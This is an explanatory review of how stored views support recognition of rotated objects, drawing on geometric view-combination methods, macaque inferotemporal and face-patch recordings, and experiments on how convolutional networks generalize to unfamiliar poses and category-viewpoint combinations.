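For an object without symmetry, a second view provides the depth information missing from the first. In *Recognition by Linear Combinations of Models*, Ullman and Basri (1991) showed how to predict further views from stored ones without computing the depth.

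Suppose an object turns about a vertical axis, and there are pictures of it at 0° and at an angle *α*. For each point, *x*(0) = *X* and *x*(*α*) = *X* cos *α* + *Z* sin *α*. Solving the second equation for *Z* and substituting the result into the formula for *x*(*θ*) gives

*x*(*θ*) = *a* *x*(0) + *b* *x*(*α*), where *a* = sin(*α* − *θ*) / sin *α* and *b* = sin *θ* / sin *α*

With stored views at 0° and 30°, the multipliers for the view at 60° are *a* = −1 and *b* = 1.732:

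*x*(60°) = −*x*(0°) + 1.732 *x*(30°)

These multipliers are the same for every point on the object, whatever its depth. The new view does not have to lie between the stored ones. The table shows a check of the formula on two points.

| Point | *x*(0°) | *x*(30°) | *x*(60°), using depth | *x*(60°), using the two views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 2, *Z* = 1 | 2 | 2.232 | 1.866 | −2 + 1.732 × 2.232 = 1.866 |
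| *X* = −1, *Z* = 3 | −1 | 0.634 | 2.098 | 1 + 1.732 × 0.634 = 2.098 |

A program can use this to recognize an object without knowing how far it has turned. It matches two points in the new picture to the same points in the stored views, which gives two equations for *a* and *b*. It then predicts where the other points should be, and a poor fit means the picture shows something else. It can also check that *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* cos *α* = 1, which is true only if the object has turned without changing shape. In the example, the left side is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1.

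For rotation about any axis, Ullman and Basri use three stored views and separate multipliers for the horizontal and vertical positions. Two views can be enough, but the method then cannot distinguish a rotated object from one that has been stretched or skewed. They tested the method on a Volkswagen and a Saab, storing three edge drawings of each car at 30° intervals. Combinations of the drawings closely matched photographs of the same car over a range of 60°, and the method easily distinguished the two cars despite their similar shapes.

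In *Linear Operator for Object Recognition*, Basri and Ullman describe a very simple network, with a single layer of connections, that turns any view of one object into the same stored view. A network they built for a pyramid produced the stored view when given a new view of the pyramid, but produced an unfamiliar figure when given a cube.

The method depends on conditions that ordinary photographs often don't meet. Every point it uses must be visible in all the views, so the front and back of a car need separate sets of stored views. The program must also match each point in the new picture to the corresponding point in the stored ones. Matching was easier in the car test because a point stays at the same height when the car turns about a vertical axis. Basri and Ullman leave the general problem to future research.

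Curved objects are also difficult because their outlines have no fixed points to match between views. The edge of a cube is a fixed line on its surface, but the outline of an egg comes from a different part of the shell in each view. Ullman and Basri handle smooth outlines with an approximation that needs five images for rotation about any axis.

Small measurement errors can also become large errors in the prediction. If the stored views were only 5° apart, the multipliers for the view at 60° would be about −9.4 and 9.9, so misplacing a point by one pixel in a stored view would move its predicted position by more than nine pixels.

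### Poggio and Edelman's network

In 1990, Poggio and Edelman proposed a network that also recognizes an object from stored views, but learns from examples instead of applying a formula for rotation. Logothetis, Vetter and colleagues (1994), in *View-based Models of 3D Object Recognition and Class-specific Invariances*, describe a version whose input is a list *v* of the positions of the object's points in the picture. Each unit in the network has one stored view *t*ᵢ and responds most strongly when the input matches it. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' responses:

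*f*(*v*) = Σ *c*ᵢ exp(−‖*v* − *t*ᵢ‖² / 2*σ*²)

Here ‖*v* − *t*ᵢ‖ is the distance between the input and the stored view, *σ* sets how quickly the response falls with distance, and *c*ᵢ is the unit's weight. A unit's response is 1 for an exact match, 0.61 at a distance of *σ*, 0.14 at 2*σ* and 0.01 at 3*σ*. If a new view lies at a distance of *σ* from two stored views, and both units have a weight of 1, their responses add up to 1.21. A view that is far from every stored view produces almost no output. Training adjusts the weights so that the output distinguishes the object from similar ones.

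Logothetis and colleagues give the example of a network that stored four views of a bent paperclip, one in each unit. Each unit responded to a broad range of views around its own. The network's output was nearly the same across views of that paperclip, and the network could distinguish it from 300 others.

The network needs many more views to recognize an object from every direction. For wire objects, which don't hide any of their own points, Basri and Ullman estimate that it needs about sixty, while their own method needs three. If sixty views were spread evenly over all directions, each would cover a patch with a radius of about 15°. The network needs more views because its design doesn't include a description of how points move when an object turns, so it can only fill in the gaps between examples. The number of views it needs is closer to the number people need, which is between 20 and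 100 for such objects according to Vetter and colleagues.

Recognizing objects by comparing flat pictures does not necessarily require a large number of views. *View Based Methods can achieve Bayes-Optimal 3D Recognition* (2007) shows that an observer who only measures how similar a new picture is to stored ones can be as accurate as one who builds a three-dimensional model, provided the observer combines the similarities correctly and includes similarities to other objects. High accuracy on new views therefore does not prove that a person or network represents objects in three dimensions.

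### What a learner needs to know

An in-plane rotation by an angle *φ* moves a point at (*x*, *y*) in the picture to

(*x* cos *φ* − *y* sin *φ*, *x* sin *φ* + *y* cos *φ*)

Depth does not appear in this formula, so a program can undo the rotation even for a completely unfamiliar object. Engineers can also build this symmetry into a network. For rotation in depth, the missing information has to come from other views of the object or from knowledge of similar objects. *Representation Learning in Sensory Cortex* (Anselmi and Poggio, 2014) presents a theory of the visual system with a similar division. In this theory, one stage handles changes of position and size for all objects, and a later stage handles changes of pose separately for classes such as faces and bodies.

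Knowledge of a class is useful when its members change in appearance in similar ways as they turn. Logothetis and colleagues call such a class "nice" and propose two ways to use it when only one view of a new member is available. With faces, for example, a system could learn from other faces how a face changes as it turns, then apply that change to the new picture. This produces virtual views without relying on symmetry. The system could also learn features that stay roughly constant as faces turn and look for them in the new picture.

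*Learning View Generalization Functions* (2007) shows that a program can learn from one set of objects how an object's appearance changes with viewpoint, and use this to recognize other objects. The tests used simulated paperclips and COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable.

These results affect the premise that more data of the same kind would not make networks reliable on unusual poses. If a million photographs of chairs never show the underside of a seat, a network has to infer what the underside looks like from other kinds of object, so failure on that view may only reflect missing information. This is a much weaker explanation for failures on photographs rotated in the image plane.

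## Viewpoint tolerance in the primate visual system and in network layers

Poggio and Edelman's network recognizes an object with units that each respond most strongly to one stored view. Neuroscientists have looked for similar cells in macaque monkeys and compared recordings from the monkeys' brains with the layers of trained networks. These comparisons test the argument's conclusion more directly than accuracy does, because they examine the processing between the image and the answer.

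In monkeys and people, signals from the eye reach area V1 at the back of the brain, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). These areas form the ventral stream. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), responses in IT depend on what an object is and tolerate changes in its position, size, pose and background.

### Making identity easy to read

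IT can't contain more information about a picture than the eye sends it. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, argue that the important thing is the format of the information. The firing rates of a group of neurons form a list of numbers, which changes as an object turns. Two objects are "tangled" if no simple rule separates their lists across poses. The rule is usually a linear readout, which multiplies each firing rate *r* by a fixed weight *w*, adds the results and compares the sum with a cutoff:

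*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … > cutoff

The table shows an invented example with two neurons at an early stage and two at a later one.

| Object | Early neurons | Later neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mug facing left | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Mug facing right | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Jug facing left | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Jug facing right | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

No linear readout of the early neurons can separate the mug from the jug. Each early neuron's average response is 2 for both objects, so any weighted sum of the responses also has the same average for both, and no cutoff can put both views of the mug on one side and both views of the jug on the other. The first later neuron responds to the difference between the two early ones, and a cutoff of 1 on its response separates the objects.

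In *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) propose that the brain recognizes objects through a largely feedforward series of steps. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* describes their hypothesis that each local group of neurons makes its output a little less tangled than its input.

The brain can be tolerant in this sense without discarding pose. In the example, the second later neuron still shows which way the object faces. Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo (2016) tested this with pictures of objects at random positions, sizes and poses on unrelated backgrounds. Position, size and pose, like identity, were all easier to read from IT than from earlier areas. According to lecture slides from Stanford, training a network to categorize objects also improved its estimates of their position, although the goal of the training was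 to ignore position. So pose information in a late layer doesn't mean the network lacks tolerance.

### Neurons tuned to one view

Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1995), in *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys*, trained two monkeys to recognize bent-wire and blob-like objects. In a task much like Bülthoff and Edelman's, the monkey watched a rocking object, then saw still pictures and pressed one lever for that object and another for similar ones. One monkey completed about 757,000 trials and the other over 1.1 million. By the time of most recordings, the monkeys recognized the test objects from every direction more than 95% of the time.

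Of 970 IT cells, 796 responded to pictures or objects of some kind. Sixty-one of these responded selectively to one or two views of a trained object, and only three responded to a particular object from any viewpoint. A view-tuned cell's response fell along a bell-shaped curve as the object turned away from the cell's best view. The standard deviation of these curves averaged about 29°, so little of the response remained 60° from the best view.

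The units in Poggio and Edelman's network behave this way. The recordings also show that an animal can recognize an object from every direction even though very few of the recorded cells do. The recordings are weaker evidence that the brain combines views as the network does, because Logothetis and colleagues selected the cells using a bell-shaped curve they had chosen in advance, and because long training on very similar objects may have produced the tuning.

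At first, the monkeys often failed to recognize objects rotated in the picture plane, and the responses of eight of the 11 cells tested depended on the angle. Over a few sessions, the monkeys came to recognize some objects at almost every angle without being told whether they were right. By contrast, their performance with rotation in depth changed very little in as many as 15 sessions. This difference is consistent with the geometry, since undoing an in-plane rotation requires no knowledge of hidden surfaces. The team couldn't record from any one cell long enough to find out whether the cells' responses changed too.

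### Face patches

Faces show how viewpoint tolerance might develop in stages. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) used brain scans of two monkeys to find six face patches, small regions of the temporal lobe that respond strongly to faces. They recorded from four of these patches, ML and MF in the middle of the lobe and AL and AM farther forward. The monkeys saw 25 unfamiliar people, each from eight directions, including above, below and behind.

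| Patch | Views that produce similar responses | Cells sensitive to identity | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML and MF | Neighboring views only | 19% | 88 milliseconds |
| AL | Mirror-image views, such as left and right profiles | 45% | 104 milliseconds |
| AM | Nearly all views except the back of the head | 73% | 124 milliseconds |

The mirror symmetry in AL was unexpected. Of 215 AL cells, 92 responded at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to a frontal face. On average, these cells responded to the less effective profile 92% as strongly as to the other. In AM, pictures of one person from two directions could produce more similar responses than pictures of two people in the same pose.

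Freiwald and Tsao suggest that cells in AL combine signals from view-specific cells for mirror-image views, and that cells in AM then combine all views of a person. The increasing delays fit this order. However, *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* reports experiments that temporarily inactivated parts of the network, and finds that the patches also work in parallel and influence one another in both directions, so they don't form a simple chain.

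It is less clear whether people have the same stages. *Representational geometry* describes mirror-symmetric responses to faces in many human visual areas, but *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) notes that some researchers attribute such findings to simpler properties of the pictures.

### When identity becomes independent of view

Tolerance can also develop over time within one area. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from 111 IT neurons while two monkeys looked at gray pictures of 45 animals and household objects. The monkeys had no training with these objects. Each object appeared for 200 milliseconds, either in side view or turned 45° about a vertical axis.

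For each 20-millisecond interval, Ratan Murty and Arun trained linear readouts to identify the view, the object within a single view, and the object across views. They trained the across-view readout on one view and tested it on the other. For objects that become much narrower when they turn, such as a motorbike, the view was easiest to read at 80 milliseconds, the object within one view at 100, and the object across views at 140. For rounder objects, the view and the object within one view were both easiest to read at 100 milliseconds, and the object across views at 120.

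To check the order of the peaks for the narrowing objects, they repeated the analysis on random resamples of the neurons. The signal for identity across views peaked later than the signal for view in 97% of the resamples and later than the signal for identity within one view in 83%, so the evidence for the first delay is stronger. However, the "view" signal may have little to do with viewpoint, because side views were generally wider and a cell could be responding to width.

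The neurons with the most tolerant responses did not respond later than the others, so slower cells don't explain the change. Freiwald and Tsao saw something similar in AL and AM, where neurons became better at distinguishing people regardless of view during the response. They attribute this to recurrent processing, which would also fit the finding that people need more time to recognize rotated objects. But neither experiment blocked recurrent signals, and feedforward signals that arrive at different times might produce the same delay.

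The monkeys' neurons may not have needed three-dimensional shape for this task. When Ratan Murty and Arun reduced the objects to silhouettes, identity across views was as easy to read as before for objects that narrow as they turn, but much harder for rounder ones. A simple model that stretched the narrower view of an object to the width of the other view predicted which groups of objects evoked the most view-tolerant late responses about as well as HMAX, an older model of the visual system. Both predictions were weak, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.35.

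Most of these pictures showed upright objects, but Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *Effect of silhouetting and inversion on view invariance*, also turned objects upside down. Responses to ordinary objects matched responses to silhouettes early on and responses to upside-down versions later. Inversion is closer to an unusual pose, and tolerance again took time to appear.

### How experience changes tolerance

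*The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes an experiment by Li and DiCarlo in which objects appeared above or below the point where a monkey was looking, and the monkey moved its eyes to them. At one of the two positions, the experimenters always swapped the object for a different one during the eye movement. The other position served as a control. IT cells that had responded more to the first object than to the second gradually lost this preference at the swapped position, and some reversed it.

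The brain may therefore learn that two images show the same object because one regularly follows the other. The same process could link different views of a chair as someone walks around it, but Li and DiCarlo tested changes in position, not viewpoint. According to *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025), the evidence that animals learn this way, without labels or rewards, is limited to a few indirect observations.

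Models show that the idea can work for viewpoint. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2026) trained networks to give similar responses to images that toddlers saw close together in time. A linear readout recognized objects more accurately from these networks than from networks trained on images that followed random eye movements or no eye movements.

Most networks that are compared with the brain learn from labelled photographs. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* argues that these networks cannot be models of how tolerance develops, since no animal receives millions of labels. The networks could still resemble the adult visual system.

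### Mirror symmetry in network layers

Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, looked for the AL pattern in networks. They rendered 225 objects in nine categories from nine directions, from left profile to right profile. For each object and layer, they made a table *D* of how different the layer's responses to each pair of views were. The difference was one minus the correlation between the two lists of responses. They then measured the correlation between

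*D*(*j*, *k*) and *D*(*j*, 10 − *k*)

where views *k* and 10 − *k* are mirror images. A high score means that the layer distinguishes between views but treats mirror-image views alike. A layer that responded identically to every view would score near zero, because only noise would remain in its table.

In AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the scores for faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals were below 0.1 in the convolutional layers but jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, where each unit receives signals from the whole picture. An untrained copy showed no such jump. Cars and boats already scored high in the early layers, probably because their fronts and backs look alike. Other convolutional networks also scored highest after combining signals across the picture, but a vision transformer didn't develop this pattern.

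The explanation has two steps. Training makes the last convolutional layer roughly equivariant to reflection, so flipping the picture flips the layer's map of responses. The next layer combines responses from all positions, which removes the difference between a map and its mirror image. If *f* is the convolutional part, *g* a reflection and *h* the sum over positions, then

*h*(*f*(*gx*)) = *h*(*g f*(*x*)) = *h*(*f*(*x*))

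Suppose one feature's responses are 0, 0, 5, 1 across a left profile and 1, 5, 0, 0 across a right profile. Both sets add up to 6. The responses across a frontal view are 0, 2, 2, 0, which add up to 4, so the sum still depends on the view.

To find out what training contributes, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained the same small network on four sets of images. Photographs of animals and vehicles produced mirror-symmetric responses to faces, although the set contained no human faces. Photographs of house numbers produced very little symmetry. It appeared when the team flipped half the house numbers and kept their labels, so that a reversed 7 still counted as a 7, but disappeared when they gave the flipped digits in the same pictures separate labels. The network becomes tolerant of reflection when its task requires it to ignore reflection.

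### From similar stages to similar mechanisms

Farzmahdi and colleagues also compared AlexNet with Freiwald and Tsao's recordings. They computed how differently each layer and each patch responded to pairs of face pictures, then correlated the layers' differences with the patches'. The middle patches matched the last convolutional layers best, AL matched the first fully connected layer, and AM matched the fully connected layers. These matches don't establish that the network and the monkey recognize objects in the same way.

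However, the match with AM came almost entirely from the part of AlexNet's response that is the same for a picture and its mirror image. The match doesn't show that AlexNet has a counterpart to AM's response to one person seen from nearly every direction.

Different mechanisms can also produce mirror symmetry. Earlier models obtained it by learning from rotating faces without labels, or by learning to recover a face's three-dimensional shape from a picture. Farzmahdi and colleagues regard these as special cases of their own explanation. The trained convolutional networks match cells in AL better than the model that learned from rotating faces in one respect: they tolerate changes in position, while that model is symmetric only about the center of the picture. The symmetry isn't necessary for recognition, since the vision transformer lacks it.

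A network's general similarity to the brain is even less specific evidence. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* reports that many different networks fit human IT, so a good fit can't identify the mechanism.

Feedforward networks also have no direct counterpart to a change over time in the same cells. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) examines such a change in the face patches. A later layer might play the same role as a later response, but showing this would require comparing the cells' responses over time with the network's responses across layers.

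Similar stages also don't reliably predict performance on unusual poses. AlexNet has the mirror-symmetric stage, yet it failed on nearly all the random poses in Alcorn and colleagues' test. Treating left and right profiles alike does little to help a network recognize an overturned bus. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that responses in AlexNet's fully connected layers changed least when they flipped a picture left to right, more when they flipped it top to bottom, and most when they rotated it by 90°.

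AlexNet's symmetry also depends mainly on local detail. When the team kept only the most influential quarter of an object's pixels and moved those pieces to random places, the mirror-symmetric pattern largely survived. This fits Ollikka and colleagues' suggestion that networks rely on local detail while people rely on the arrangement of parts. Recording from AL while monkeys view faces scrambled in the same way would test whether AL and AlexNet also use similar features.

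## Generalization to category and viewpoint combinations absent from training

The networks that researchers have compared with monkeys' brains mostly learned from photographs in which an object's category and pose are correlated. When such a network fails to recognize an overturned bus, it may have learned too little about buses or about overturned vehicles, or it may be unable to combine what it has learned about each. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by controlling which images the network is trained on.

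### Withholding cells from a grid

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, arranged images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.) They trained networks on some cells and tested them on others. A small grid might look like this:

| | Front | Side | Back |
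|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Training | Training | Test |
| Car | Test | Training | Training |
| Tank | Training | Test | Training |

A network trained on this grid has seen buses from two angles and other vehicles from behind. If it fails on buses seen from behind, the new combination must be the cause, because the network has already seen both buses and rear views.

Madan and colleagues used photographs from iLab-2M of six kinds of toy vehicle, each seen from six horizontal angles, giving 36 combinations of category and viewpoint. For Biased-Cars, they rendered five car models in city streets with varied lighting and clutter, and divided the quarter turn from front to side into five steps of 18°. They also made two collections of handwritten digits, in which nine positions or nine sizes replaced the viewpoints.

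In every grid, they withheld one cell from each row and column for testing. They then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining cells, keeping the total number of images fixed. With 70,000 iLab-2M images, a network trained on 18 cells saw about 3,900 images per cell, while one trained on all 30 saw about 2,300. Any improvement from adding cells must therefore come from greater variety.

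The networks had to identify both the category and the viewpoint, and Madan and colleagues scored them by the geometric mean of the two accuracies. A network with 90% accuracy on category and 40% on viewpoint would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%.

On all four datasets, scores on the withheld combinations of category and viewpoint rose substantially as the training images covered more combinations. Scores on new images of the trained combinations fell somewhat, because the images of each category and viewpoint were more varied. A test limited to familiar combinations would therefore favor the less varied training set.

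Adding cells also makes it more likely that a withheld view has a close neighbor in training, which could explain the improvement. To check this, Madan and colleagues trained first on the cells nearest in angle to the withheld ones, then added increasingly distant cells. Scores on the withheld cells still rose.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, ran similar experiments with pairs of properties such as color and shape. Accuracy on new combinations improved when the training set included more colors, shapes and pairings, but not when it only included more images of the combinations it already had. They picked the version of each network that scored best on the test images, an unusual advantage, so stopping the training at a bad moment does not explain the remaining failures.

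With enough variety, the networks' representations became additive. The list of numbers for a red square, for example, was roughly one list for "red" plus another for "square". If category and viewpoint combined in this way, the representation of an unseen combination would follow from three familiar ones:

bus from behind = bus from the front + car from behind − car from the front

Uselis and colleagues proved that if representations are exactly additive, two training combinations for each color and each shape are enough for perfect accuracy on all the others. The encoders they tested, DINOv2 and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but made errors, which suggests that their representations are only partly additive.

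These experiments support the premise that more data of the same kind does not remove the loss of accuracy on unusual poses. But more varied training images helped ordinary networks without changes to their design, as they did with objects in unusual surroundings.

### Sharing a network between two tasks

Identifying an object's category and identifying its viewpoint each require ignoring the other property. Madan and colleagues therefore compared two designs. In the shared design, both tasks used the same convolutional layers, and only the final layers were separate. In the separate design, each task had its own network.

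With all five architectures that Madan and colleagues tried, separate networks did much better than shared ones on the category and viewpoint combinations withheld from training. On new images of the trained combinations, shared networks did equally well or slightly better. When networks shared only their early layers, scores on the withheld combinations fell gradually as more layers were shared.

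Having twice as many units does not explain why a pair of separate networks outperforms a shared one. On Biased-Cars, separate networks with a quarter of the usual number of units per layer outperformed a shared network with four times the usual number, despite having only an eighth as many units in total.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier learns only to name categories, like the category half of the separate design, so a conflict between recognizing categories and recognizing viewpoints cannot explain its errors on unusual poses.

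### How units specialize

To explain these results, Madan and colleagues examined single units in the last convolutional layer. They averaged each unit's activity in every cell of the grid and scaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. A unit's preferred category is the row with the highest average. Its selectivity *S* compares the average for that row, *â*, with the average for all other rows, *ā*:

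*S* = (*â* − *ā*) / (*â* + *ā*)

Its invariance *I* depends on how much its activity varies across viewpoints within the preferred row:

*I* = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity)

The specialization score is the geometric mean of the two:

*Γ* = √(*S* × *I*)

Suppose a unit has an average activity of 0.8 for the Ford Thunderbird, one of the models in Biased-Cars, and 0.2 for the other cars. Its selectivity is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. If its activity for the Thunderbird ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialization is √0.48, or about 0.69.

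A second unit might have activities of 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.1 for the Thunderbird at the five viewpoints. Its average for the Thunderbird is again 0.8, so if its average for the other cars is 0.2, its selectivity is also 0.6. But its invariance is only 0.1 and its specialization about 0.24. This unit would help little in recognizing a Thunderbird from the fifth viewpoint.

Swapping rows and columns gives the corresponding scores for units that respond to one viewpoint regardless of the car. Madan and colleagues called a unit a category unit if it was more selective for category than for viewpoint, and a viewpoint unit otherwise. About half the units in shared networks were of each kind.

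Like accuracy on the withheld cells, specialization increased as networks trained on more cells and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Networks differed more in the invariance of their units than in selectivity. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that networks might also generalize in ways that scores for single units do not capture.

### Objects seen in only a few poses

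The withheld views in iLab-2M and Biased-Cars were ordinary ones, such as the side of an upright car. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, tested the full range of poses. They trained each network to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 different airplanes. The training images showed between 10 and 40 of these in every pose ("fully seen") and the rest only in a narrow band of poses ("partially seen"). In one band, an airplane could turn all the way around one axis, but only about 6° in either direction around a second and about 14° around the third.

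Cooper and colleagues tested whether the networks could recognize the partially seen objects in all other poses. Every training set had 200,000 images, or 4,000 per object, so the amount of data stayed the same as the number of fully seen objects increased. Besides airplanes, they used cars and block figures like those in Shepard and Metzler's mental rotation experiment.

Average accuracy on the new poses rose with the number of fully seen objects, but the gain was much larger for some poses than for others. Cooper and colleagues described the pattern with three predictors, each comparing a new pose with the poses in the training band.

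The small-rotation predictor measures how far the new pose is from the nearest familiar one. If the angle between them is *φ*, its value is

*A* = 1 − *φ* / 180°

A pose 45° from the nearest familiar pose has a value of 0.75.

The in-plane predictor measures how close the rotation between a familiar pose and the new one comes to being in-plane. It takes the axis of that rotation and the angle *ψ* between this axis and the line of sight:

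*E* = |cos *ψ*|

The value is 1 for an in-plane rotation, 0.5 if the rotation axis is 60° from the line of sight, and 0 if it is perpendicular to the line of sight. Since the training band contains many familiar poses, the predictor uses the one that gives the highest value.

The silhouette predictor covers poses in which an object's outline is similar to its outline in a familiar pose. For example, an airplane has a similar outline from above and from below. Cooper and colleagues rotated each familiar pose by 180° to find its counterpart, then calculated the other two measures from these counterparts.

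Cooper and colleagues passed all these values through S-shaped curves and added the results. They tuned the curves to make this sum correlate as strongly as possible with a network's accuracy across poses. The correlation was above 0.8 in every condition. It measures how well the predictors fit the accuracy pattern after tuning.

For airplanes and cars, the in-plane predictor was more accurate than the small-rotation predictor. The reverse was true for the block figures, which have little symmetry. The silhouette predictor mattered only in special cases, such as when networks that had seen some airplanes only from the front could also recognize them from behind.

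As the number of fully seen objects rose, the in-plane predictor matched accuracy better and the small-rotation predictor matched it worse. Experience with other objects therefore helped mainly in poses that were in-plane rotations of familiar poses. Accuracy stayed at or below chance (2% with 50 objects) in poses that were difficult according to the formula. The pattern was similar in four architectures, including a vision transformer, and in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

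The advantage of in-plane rotation fits the geometry, since rotating an object in the image plane exposes no hidden surfaces. Cooper and colleagues point out, however, that the networks could tell fully seen airplanes apart in every pose, so the images in the difficult poses contained enough detail to distinguish them. This doesn't show that the familiar views of a partially seen airplane contained enough information to work out how it would look in the other poses.

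Cooper and colleagues also measured invariance, or how similarly units in the second-to-last layer responded to familiar and new poses of the same object. Higher invariance went with higher accuracy on new poses of the partially seen objects. Across experiments, invariance for these objects was usually within about 0.1 of that for the fully seen ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooper and colleagues suggest that units learn to detect a feature, perhaps the shape of a wing, in many poses of the fully seen objects, then respond to it on partially seen objects too. The benefit extended from airplanes to block figures and vice versa.

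### When only some classes vary

Other experiments found less transfer. In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) altered the training images of only some categories, then tested networks on altered images from every category. The 12 alterations included blur, noise and in-plane rotation by 90° or 180°. They tested rotation using photographs of 388 people's faces, with each person as a category.

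When Zaidi and colleagues altered images from more categories in the training set, networks became better at recognizing altered images from the remaining categories. The improvement was large for blur but only a few percent for rotation.

When the training set contained rotated photographs of only a few people, the networks recognized those people's rotated faces almost perfectly, because the rotation itself narrowed the possible answers. If only three people appeared upside down in training, for example, a network could learn that any upside-down face belonged to one of them. The errors support this explanation, since the networks mostly mistook other people's rotated faces for the faces they had seen rotated in training.

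Cooper and colleagues' networks could have used the same shortcut, since most poses appeared in training only with fully seen objects. This may explain why accuracy on the partially seen objects sometimes fell below chance.

It is unclear why rotation transferred so poorly between faces when in-plane rotation transferred best between airplanes. Perhaps this is because Zaidi and colleagues used only two large rotations, while the fully seen airplanes appeared at all the angles in between. Telling hundreds of faces apart may also depend on finer details. Neither team tested these explanations.

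Much more pretraining does not necessarily solve the problem. For *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered 50 objects in each of 54 classes and fine-tuned 11 existing networks, including CLIP, on the images. When the training images showed every object in its usual pose, accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on other poses.

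Ibrahim and colleagues then varied the pose of some objects in half the classes, and report an average gap of 60 points. This figure may not be directly comparable with the previous one, because its caption describes a difference between the varied and unvaried classes. Only classes very similar to one of the varied classes benefited. Similarity here refers to the meanings of the class names, which is a rough guide to similarity of shape. Varying the pose in all classes narrowed the gap, but it was still quite large when half the images showed unusual poses.

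### Common and rare classes

In everyday image collections, common classes usually show more variation than rare ones because they have many more pictures. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether rare classes benefit from what a network learns about common ones. Their training sets had 7,864 images of handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 in the largest class and five in the smallest. In one version, they rotated each image by a random angle.

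To measure invariance, they compared a network's probabilities for a test image before and after a further rotation. If *p*ⱼ is the probability of class *j* before the rotation and *q*ⱼ the probability after it, the change is

Σ *p*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

This is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. If a network assigns two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% before the rotation and 50% each after it, the divergence is about 0.37.

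The divergence was small for the largest classes and grew as classes became smaller. Showing rare classes more often during training helped only partly, because it repeated the same few images at the same angles. The trend also appeared when every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes differed only in having more altered versions of them, so the variety of alterations matters more than the number of characters.

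Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network to learn the alterations from the whole collection and apply them to images of every class, including the rare ones. This raised average accuracy across classes from 42.2% to 50.0% for changes in background brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for changes in stroke thickness. They did not try the method on rotation because they knew of no network of this type that had learned to rotate images.

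### Transfer to entirely new objects

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained networks on rendered objects without surface texture from ten ShapeNet classes, such as buses, knives and tables. For the viewpoint experiment, they placed cameras all the way around each object at nine heights. They tested the networks on objects from ten other classes, including guitars, sofas and airplanes, and on photographs from ETH-80, which shows objects from 41 viewpoints.

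Biscione and Bowers trained copies of a network to decide whether two pictures showed the same object, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy. They trained different copies on in-plane rotation, on changes in viewpoint, and on objects in a fixed pose.

| Test objects and training | In-plane rotation | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| New ShapeNet classes, trained with the change | 96.6% | 82.7% |
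| New ShapeNet classes, trained on a fixed pose | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| ETH-80 photographs, trained with the change | 92.9% | 66.7% |
| ETH-80 photographs, trained on a fixed pose | 51.9% | 53.8% |

Training on some objects clearly helped with others, although viewpoint transferred less well than in-plane rotation, especially to photographs.

Biscione and Bowers also trained seven ordinary classifiers on the same ten classes. They compared each classifier's representation of a new object with its representations of five candidates, one of which was the same object from another viewpoint. The most similar candidate was the correct one in about 70% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. Training on 50 objects, five per class, worked as well as training on thousands. But the training had to include the right kind of change, since networks trained on in-plane rotation did no better with new viewpoints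 than networks trained on a fixed pose.

### Why the results differ

In Biscione and Bowers' viewpoint experiment, every training object appeared from the same range of viewpoints, so viewpoint could not help a network identify the object. In the less successful experiments, only some objects or classes appeared in varied poses, so a network could use an unusual pose as evidence for one of them.

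The two studies also differed in what the networks had to learn about the test objects. Biscione and Bowers compared representations of new objects without any further training. Cooper and colleagues' networks had to learn a label for each partially seen airplane from a narrow band of poses, which could teach them features that work only in that band. Biscione and Bowers warn of a similar problem in their own networks, which might lose their acquired tolerance if trained to classify new objects in a single pose. Labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the units in Cooper and colleagues' networks were less invariant in the poses where the networks failed.

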